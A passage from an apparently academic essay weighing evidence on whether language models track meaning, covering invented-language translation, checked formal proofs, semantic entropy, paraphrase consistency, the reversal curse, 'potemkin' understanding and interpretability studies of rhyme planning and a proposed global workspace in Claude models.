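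A sceptic could answer that training text contains many grammar exercises, puzzles and programming manuals in which someone states a rule and then applies it. Instruction tuning adds many more. A model might have learned from these that when a text assigns a role to a symbol, the text that follows uses the symbol in that role. It could apply this pattern to a language it had never seen.

This explanation is probably correct, but accepting it means accepting most of what the sceptic wants to deny. The pattern is not tied to particular symbols, so a model has to fill in the details from each new description. To use "-jx" correctly, it must work out from the description what "-jx" does and identify which sentences need it. Its output would then depend on the content of the instruction, even though the model learned to do this from statistics.

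A model could fill in some of the details by matching labels instead of using their meaning. If the prompt says that "-jx" indicates the past tense and also labels an ending in the source sentence "past tense", the model could connect the two without any grasp of time. A researcher could test this by describing the endings in different words, for example by saying in one place that "-jx" is for things that have already happened. Matching labels would then fail, but a model that used the meaning of the descriptions should still succeed.

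Label matching also becomes a less convincing explanation with more instructions, because the model has to combine their results in the right order and keep the family relationships straight. The exact translations are therefore good evidence against the strong reading of the slogan. They are less informative about the mechanism, because Zimmerman and colleagues examined only the output. Researchers could get the kind of evidence that exists for Othello by editing a model's internal record of a tense and checking whether the ending changes to match.

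The results for pretraining alone are much weaker. Zimmerman and colleagues say that the strong reading fails even for base models, but they tested only one, Llama. It failed the story test and scored 0 on the harder translation. It succeeded on the verb rules and in comparisons with random strings, which suggests some sensitivity to the instructions but falls well short of exact translation.

### Proofs that a program can check

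New mathematics is a more demanding test of the same kind. If nobody has proved a theorem before, no training text contains its proof, and fluent mathematical prose is of little use if one step is wrong. When a language model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can reject it unless every step follows from earlier ones.

The model would still have generated the proof by drawing tokens from a distribution. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that models can solve problems by imitating how people think out loud, but that they remain incapable of valid deduction because their output depends on probabilities. An accepted proof is a counterexample to the second claim. The probability of each token can depend on which steps are valid, just as the probabilities in the weather program depended on the weather.

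How much a success shows about the model also depends on how many attempts it made. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that a whole proof is correct is then 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. With 100,000 attempts and an automatic checker to pick out the correct ones, the model would probably find a proof, but that success would be due partly to the search and the checker. Success in the first few attempts would be much better evidence that the model itself was likely to produce a correct proof.

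The rules of logic are designed so that true premises never lead to a false conclusion, so a model that reliably finds valid steps in a formal proof is sensitive to entailment, which is part of meaning. This holds even if, as a sceptic might object, the model writes proofs the way Lean checks them, without knowing what the symbols stand for. Researchers could test this sensitivity by changing one symbol in a theorem to make it false. A model that tracks the theorem's meaning should stop finding a proof, and preferably give a counterexample, while one that relies on the look of mathematical text might argue just as confidently for the false version.

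Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant. If the model translated the problem from ordinary English, people who know the subject have to check the translation, because a proof of the wrong theorem can pass every automatic test. Unlike the proof alone, a correct translation would be evidence about whether the model tracks the meaning of ordinary sentences.

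None of this would show that pretraining is enough, because success after training on checked answers can't be evidence that predicting web text would have produced the same ability. Kempt and Lavie distinguish sharply between reasoning models, which developers also train on checked answers, and models that have only been pretrained, which they think might still deserve the name "stochastic parrots". That distinction is too sharp, because Othello-GPT learned to track the board from prediction alone.

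Pretraining may still supply much of what the later training uses, since a reward can reinforce a correct proof only after the model has produced one. To measure pretraining's share, researchers could give the base model and the finished model the same problems and the same number of attempts, then count the valid proofs from each.

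## Whether meaning stays fixed across samples, paraphrases and uses of a concept

A chatbot that samples its tokens can answer the same question ten times in ten different ways. The answers may differ only in wording, or they may state different facts. People vary their wording too. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who has to write the same paper a second time and would change the phrasing but keep much the same content. If a language model tracks only wording, its random draws could easily change the content as well, which is a reason to measure how often they do.

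### Entropy over meanings

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed computing it over the meanings of a model's answers instead of their exact words. They called the result semantic entropy. The method has three steps:

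1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a second, smaller model, trained to recognise entailment, to compare the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

The formula is

H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the combined probability of all the answers in group c.

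The entailment model receives each answer together with the question. "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand to check the grouping and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers when asked where a composer was born, and each answer counts equally.

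| What the ten answers say | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten say Vienna | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Five say Vienna, three Prague, two Graz | 3.32 bits | 1.49 bits |

The first column of numbers is log₂ 10 in both rows because each row has ten different strings. The 1.49 comes from −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2). Entropy over wordings is the same whether the answers all name Vienna or are split among three cities.

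Kuhn and colleagues give a smaller example that uses probabilities instead of counts. A model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 1.36 bits, but merging the two answers that mean the same thing lowers it to 0.47.

### Finding invented answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the method to look for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

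The researchers tested six versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1 and once more at temperature 0.1, which served as its best answer. They then checked whether high entropy among the ten answers predicted that the best answer was wrong. They scored each method by ROC-AUC, which here measures how well it ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, entropy over wordings averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

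The method also works on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and a program split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. If the new answers agreed with each other and with the original claim, the claim was more likely to be true. The questions are necessary because a model that rewrites a paragraph may give the same facts in a different order, such as mentioning somebody's profession before her family.

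Some errors come from how the method groups answers. When one of a model's answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different meanings, because the year doesn't entail the exact date, and raised a false alarm.

A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy can't detect errors a model repeats every time, because it measures whether the model's answers agree, not whether they are true. If many web pages give the composer's birthplace as Vienna when she was born in Graz, a model may give Vienna in all ten answers, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with such errors.

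Consistent answers don't quite show that a model tracks meaning, either. The results show that random sampling can change a model's words without changing the fact it states, and that disagreement about facts provides information about errors that disagreement about words does not. But a model could answer "Vienna" every time because that word often appears near the composer's name, in which case it would give the same answer if asked where she died. And because the second model groups the answers, neat groups are not evidence that the first model could sort them.

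Disagreement between samples is equally ambiguous. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer. That seems fair, but the missing belief concerns only one fact. A student who guesses between two dates for a battle doesn't know when it took place, but she understands the question. The sotorasib answers look similar, because G12C and G12D are both mutant forms of the protein KRAS, so even the wrong answer is the right kind of thing. We wouldn't expect so close an answer from a system that was insensitive to the question, although one that had only learned which terms appear near the drug's name might give it.

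### The same fact in different words

A researcher can reword a question instead of repeating it. Wahle points out that "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning but leaves every other word in place. A model that tracks meaning should treat the two sentences in the first pair as equivalent and the two in the second pair as different.

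Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether BERT and similar models gave the same answer to paraphrases. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For the network that broadcast a television series, for example, a model had to complete both "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on". The researchers considered only answers of the right kind, in this case networks, so a model couldn't fail by answering "television".

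The largest BERT model gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 61.1% of pairs. It was right about 48.1% of the facts when tested with one standard wording, but only 29.5% when it had to be right under every wording. A benchmark with a single wording would therefore have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

However, the consistency score is hard to interpret alone, because a system can be consistent while ignoring the subject of the sentence. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that does this by always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time.

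BERT was also inconsistent partly because it lacked the relevant facts. On facts that it got right under at least one wording, its answers to different wordings matched 65.2% of the time, compared with 48.1% on facts that it never got right. If anything, this understates the difference, because giving many different answers makes it more likely that one is correct. Elazar and colleagues describe such self-contradiction as an error that people rarely make. That is surely true of people who know which network showed *Homeland*, but someone who has no idea might well name different networks on different days.

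Still, 65.2% is low for facts that the model had partly learned, and gaps in its knowledge can't explain all of the inconsistency. BERT's training doesn't directly aim at consistency. When the researchers added a penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases, BERT became more consistent, even on kinds of fact that the extra training had not covered. BERT and its relatives are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the lesson about the baseline applies to any model.

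### Learned facts that work in only one direction

A reader of the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" learns both who Tereshkova was and who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on a fact in one order fail to learn it in the reverse order.

They invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", so that no model could have seen them. They then trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 answered new questions correctly.

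| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is lower partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name.)

The model might have learned the reverse fact too weakly to give it as the top answer. To test this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training data. They found no detectable difference in any of 12 comparisons across four model sizes. A smaller model trained on 40,000 documents did no better.

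GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the child when given the parent in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. But base models from the first Llama family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

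The training loss suggests an explanation. When a model trains on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", the loss on the description is

−log P(the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* | Uriah Hawthorne is)

Training lowers this by changing what the network computes when it reads the name. To answer the reverse question, the network needs a high value for

P(Uriah Hawthorne | the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is)

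The loss for that sentence doesn't include this probability. A person would use the same fact to give both answers, but the model uses a different computation for each, and training has adjusted only one of them.

If this explanation is right, changing how models are trained should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained partly to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. On the same reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Further training with a modified method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact, which also greatly improved performance on reversal. All these models still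 write by drawing tokens from a distribution, so the failure can't be a consequence of generating text by probability.

Ordinary training data hides the problem for well-known facts, since these appear in both orders somewhere. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A model that reasons in steps might sometimes find the right answer by listing actors, recalling each one's mother, and looking for a match, but the asymmetry in what it has stored would remain.

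The failure concerns what a model learns from its training texts. When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt instead, the three larger sizes of GPT-3 reversed it every time. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, always did so when the name came first and did so about 97% of the time when the description came first. But the test was easy, because a model could pass by copying the most recent name or description. The prompt contained three solved examples, then one statement and a question about it. Prompts with several people and descriptions would better test whether models can use a stated relation in either direction. The experiments on binding, in which swapping labels inside a model changed its answers about who lived where, show that models can link the right pairs when a text contains more than one.

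So "A is B" has very different effects in a prompt and in the training data. A critic can fairly say that a system didn't understand a sentence if it read it hundreds of times and still can't answer the obvious question about it. The reply is that people, too, have separate abilities to understand a text as they read it and to remember it for years. An amnesiac can follow a conversation that she won't remember. I wouldn't push the comparison far, because although Berglund and colleagues note that people are worse at reciting the alphabet and recalling lists backwards, they know of no human case as stark as 96.7% against 0.1%.

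### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one, so teachers accept a good definition as a sign of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference is unsafe for language models.

People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly. A short exam can test people's understanding of a concept if each misunderstanding they actually have would produce at least one wrong answer. If a model misunderstands the concept in other ways, it can pass the same exam while still misjudging whether some examples or statements of it are correct. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of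 the Potemkin legend.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
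| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly labeled the word as non-rhyming.

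*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. This is a reasonable objection to the first task, but the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. The post is more convincing when it points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that nobody can say how unusual the models' failure rates are without giving people the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues address the worry about difficulty only by giving examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make.

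A correct definition of a haiku is more probable text than a new haiku on a given subject, so we would expect a gap like the one between 94.2% and the lower scores if the models had partly memorised the definitions. Applying a concept sometimes also requires abilities that defining it doesn't. Rhyme, for example, depends on sound, and a text-only model has to work out sounds from spelling and from what people write about pronunciation.

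Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. This test needs no human judge, but a model that applied the wrong definition consistently would still pass. For example, a model that always treated haikus as having lines of five, eight and five syllables would write poems in that form and then classify them as haikus.

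In another test, each model wrote and answered new questions related to one it had answered correctly, then graded its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One question was about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the rate of such disagreements as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. But a mistake can be a slip rather than a misunderstanding, and many people who understand what a cousin is would get that question wrong.

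### Newer models

Later studies of related abilities have found that models make one kind of error more than the opposite kind. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to judge definitions from an international standard. They used 4,618 correct definitions and a falsified version of each, made by deleting a phrase or replacing some of the words. All five models were much better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting true ones, although the researchers had expected them to recognise the correct definitions and miss the subtle errors. Most of the models looked for faults, or even invented them, whereas Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway.

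Such a bias makes the score on false definitions misleading on its own. A model that rejects 90% of false definitions and 30% of true ones can tell them apart fairly well. One that rejects 90% of both can't tell them apart at all, yet it gets the same score on the false ones. Some of the falsified definitions were also easy to spot from their wording. Deleting "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter left "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained", which a reader could reject without knowing what a hyperparameter is, because "it" refers to nothing.

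*TempoBench* (2025) tests separately whether models can follow a system's steps and whether they can explain its behaviour. Every leading model tested got at least 75% of the steps right. When asked to identify causes, models without extended reasoning found about 94% of them, but only about 48% of what they listed was correct. Over 94% of the steps they got wrong included too much rather than too little. Copying out most of the available conditions would produce this pattern. With extended reasoning, the models listed less and a larger share of it was correct, but they missed about half of the causes.

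The two studies show that strong performance on one use of a concept doesn't guarantee strong performance on another, including in models released well after GPT-4o. Neither study repeats the experiment on definitions and applications.

### What inconsistency can prove

Language models don't always respond the same way to sentences that say the same thing. This shows that they don't track meaning perfectly, but it doesn't show that they fail to track it at all. People don't track meaning perfectly either. They got about 15% of the simple questions about who did what to whom wrong, even with the text in front of them. Zhicheng Lin calls the choice between "thinks like humans" and "no understanding at all" a false one, and recommends asking which specific tasks a system can perform reliably.

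Partial tracking and no tracking should still produce different errors. Suppose a researcher tells a model that Ann gave Bob the key and asks who has it. She then tries a paraphrase, "Bob received the key from Ann", and a reversal, "Bob gave Ann the key". The table shows how five imaginary systems would answer over many such stories.

| System | Same answer after the paraphrase | Different answer after the reversal |
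|---|---|---|
| Always says Bob | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Names the last person mentioned | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the story but slips one time in five | 68% | 68% |
| Follows the story perfectly | 100% | 100% |

The fourth system gives the same answer to a paraphrase when it is right both times or wrong both times, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It is therefore less consistent than the system that always says Bob, even though, of the two, only the fourth system's answers depend on the story. For the same reason, BERT's 61.1% is impossible to interpret without also knowing how often its answers changed when they should have.

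A system is harder to classify if it names whoever comes right after "gave" and guesses when the story has no "gave" in it. It would score 100% on stories told with "gave" and 50% on stories told with "received". Overall, it would be right about three quarters of the time, nearly as often as the system that slips. But its errors would all fall on "received" stories, while the slips would fall on both kinds. Repeated sampling would help to expose the difference. If the guesses are random, ten answers to the same "received" story would split about evenly between Ann and Bob, while ten answers to a "gave" story would all agree. This method would be less effective at detecting a model that names the last person mentioned, because its ten answers would always agree, even when they were wrong.

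## Planning ahead within a sentence: the rhyme experiment

A language model writes one token at a time, but the probability of each token can, in principle, depend on how the sentence is likely to end. To find out whether real models work this way, researchers have to look inside them, and rhyming poems are a convenient test. The last word of a line must rhyme with the line before it and also make sense, which is easier if the writer chooses the word early.

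A model could also improvise, writing most of the line before it looks for a rhyme. Either method can produce a good couplet, so we can't tell from the finished poem which one the model used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to find out.

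### Features and attribution graphs

Most individual units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, whose 30 million artificial units are called features, to imitate part of Claude. Only a few features are active at a time, and many each respond to one recognisable concept. If a feature is active mainly in text about Texas, for example, the researchers label it "Texas".

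The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for Claude's own units. It keeps Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. For each prompt, the researchers also add terms that correct for the difference between the replacement's activations and Claude's. Nobody can interpret these terms, but they give some idea of how much the features miss.

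An attribution graph is a diagram of how the replacement model produces one output token from a prompt. Most of its points are features, and its arrows show how strongly one feature raised or lowered another. The researchers remove everything that made little difference and group related features by hand.

One of their graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which is a weaker form of reasoning.

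The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Claude name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Claude was finding the capital of whichever state its activations represented.

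Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful graphs capture only a small part of what Claude does. They also chose their examples from the successes, so the results are good evidence that Claude can work in these ways but poor evidence of how often it does.

### A couplet that ends in "rabbit"

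The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. Under greedy decoding, Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features that respond to the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both candidates. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise the rhyme.

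When the "rabbit" features were suppressed at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and earlier words in the line changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the altered lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. If Claude picked its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, we would not expect the suppression to change the middle.

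The researchers could even make Claude end a line with a word that didn't rhyme. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". Doing this at the line break changed the final word, but doing it at any other token they tried had no effect. Claude therefore seems to store its candidate endings at the line break and use them later.

To test this more widely, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" before the second line in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it normally wrote about a peaceful night. With "green" it wrote about a meadow, and with "rabbit" it described moonlight on the path of a lone white rabbit. Both times, it wrote a sensible line that led to the word the researchers had chosen.

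One of the published lines ends in "hare", although the researchers had activated the features for "rabbit". This suggests that the features carry some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling and sound, but it is only one line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The replacement model may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or Claude may sometimes write a line without planning its last word.

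A simple program could plan a word without meaning anything by it. It could choose "rabbit" from a rhyming dictionary and then build the line backwards, using counts of which words usually come before which. The earlier words would lead up to the ending, but the program would track almost nothing about rabbits or hunger. The experiment therefore answers the objection about writing one token at a time, but it doesn't show that Claude has any communicative intent. It is evidence about meaning because the rest of the line changes to suit the new ending.

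### Rhymes in other models

The evidence about Claude comes from a few examples in a single model whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Maar and colleagues therefore used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines that rhymed with one sound, did the same for a second sound, and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token, either the last word of a new first line or the line break after it. In most cases, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as it rhymed with the original sound when the activations were left unchanged. The rate was clearly lower only in the models that were worst at rhyming.

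A model that doesn't plan ahead could also produce this result. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may change the stored information about how that line sounds. A model that used this information only when generating the rhyming word would then produce the wrong rhyme.

A further test gives better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written normally, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. Although nothing in the prompt now required a rhyme, every model chose words with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already made that rhyme more likely.

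In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word internally and that representation both causes the word and shapes the text before it. Some models did this on an easier task, where features for a word such as "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a" before it. When the models wrote couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

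Maar and colleagues call planning a universal mechanism, which seems too strong. A model can pass their missing-word test by slightly favouring the right rhyme, which it could do without having settled on an ending. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes between rhyme information that a probe can read and rhyme information that the model uses. In all three model families it covers, a probe could read this information at the line break in larger models. However, activation patching showed that even when the information was strong, there was not always a place in the model where the plan controlled the output. Whether such a place formed depended on the model's size and design.

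### The opposite of "small" in three languages

A plan for a rhyme depends partly on sound. Researchers can separate meaning from sound and spelling by giving a model the same request in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for all three prompts shared features for smallness, opposites and largeness. They also included separate features that tracked the language and helped to select the right word.

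The sharing was only partial. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs. English also had an advantage, because the features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

Interventions showed that Claude used the shared features. The researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but left the rest of the computation in place. The edit from opposites to synonyms worked only at an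 unusually high strength, about four times the features' normal activity, so it doesn't show that ordinary changes in those features would have the same effect.

The researchers also compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. Translations of the same paragraph shared the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

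These features come close to what tracking meaning requires, because they stay active when the same request is put in completely different words. Claude uses them to answer the question, wherever they came from. A sceptic could object that Claude learned to connect the words from translations in its training text, without any link to small or large things. That may be true, and it would matter for grounding.

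### Words that a model is ready to write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that tested planning and two-step inference in newer Claude models with a different tool. They wanted to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones:

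J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the list of activations at token t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the list in the final layer at token t′. Averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the influence of any particular context. Multiplying a new set of activations by J, then converting the result into scores for the vocabulary, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model write. For a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

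The researchers then replaced one concept in the activations with another and left everything else unchanged. The table shows some of the results from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Normal answer | Exchange | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | coming fight | "fight" becomes "light" | morning light |
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | 8 | "spider" becomes "ant" | 6 |
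| Opposite of "small", in Chinese | 大 (big) | English "big" becomes "long" | 长 (long) |
| A famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | García Márquez | "Spanish" becomes "French" | Victor Hugo |

Swapping the planned rhyme in the couplet again changed an earlier word, from "coming" to "morning". On 50 two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the answer that matched the new step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

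These exchanges might have worked only because the activations for related words resemble each other. The activations for "spider" could contain a little of "8", for example, so that replacing them with those for "ant" brought in a little of "6". To test this, the researchers compared exchanging the middle step with exchanging the answer directly. If exchanging the middle step worked only by bringing in part of the answer, both exchanges should have taken effect at about the same depth, but exchanging the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's layers.

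Gurnee and colleagues call the activations their lens identifies the J-space, and compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists think makes information available to many parts of the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the idea by contrasting planning a shopping trip with adjusting one's posture without noticing. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer, and the model could do a lot without it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

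Removing the most active parts of the J-space had a similarly uneven effect. When the removal was heaviest, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also wrote worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold every step in its activations.

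Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed little after the removal, which partly supports the view that ordinary fluent writing needs little internal reasoning. But the Spanish experiment shows that some of the processing outside the J-space is sensitive to meaning. Even after the exchange, the model detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish passage, so it still had information about the language in some other form.

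### What outside researchers concluded

Anthropic invited several experts to respond to the study and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, see many parallels with the brain but also large differences, such as Claude's lack of a body and lasting memories of its conversations. They argue that looking inside language models can now help resolve the dispute over whether the models are superficial "parrots".

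Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote that the findings are strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat learned associations. They were less sure that the J-space is a single workspace, because the attention heads that spread its contents might carry only fragments of them. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a separate explanation of the method, concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

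Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Othello networks, gave the most useful response for judging the planning result. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The multilingual experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks his team may have made mistakes or that Qwen may be less capable than Claude.

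His team's two-step questions also gave a less convincing result than Anthropic's. In Qwen, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, as one would expect if the activations for "France" and "Paris" were simply similar. In Claude, the comparison of layers had provided evidence against that explanation. The evidence for two-step inference in Claude is still good, but other models may not answer such questions in the same way.

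### Whether errors must add up

Another argument against writing one token at a time is that mistakes accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, a text of 1,000 tokens comes out entirely right about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a text of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. A model would be almost certain to make an error in a long enough text, however good it was at choosing each token.

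The arithmetic is correct, but the chance of an error is rarely independent of the rest of the text. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting each token wrong in the 2% of texts that cover subjects it handles badly, and makes no mistakes in the others. The average chance of an error per token is still 0.001, but 98% of the texts have no errors.

Later tokens can also correct earlier ones. Suppose that a text leaves the right track with probability e at each token, and that once it has done so, each later token has a probability r of bringing it back. The probability that the text is on track after n tokens is

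P(n) = r / (e + r) + (e / (e + r)) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is zero, this reduces to the original formula. The table uses an error chance of 0.001 and invented values of r.

| Chance of recovery at each token | On track after 1,000 tokens | After 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 50% |
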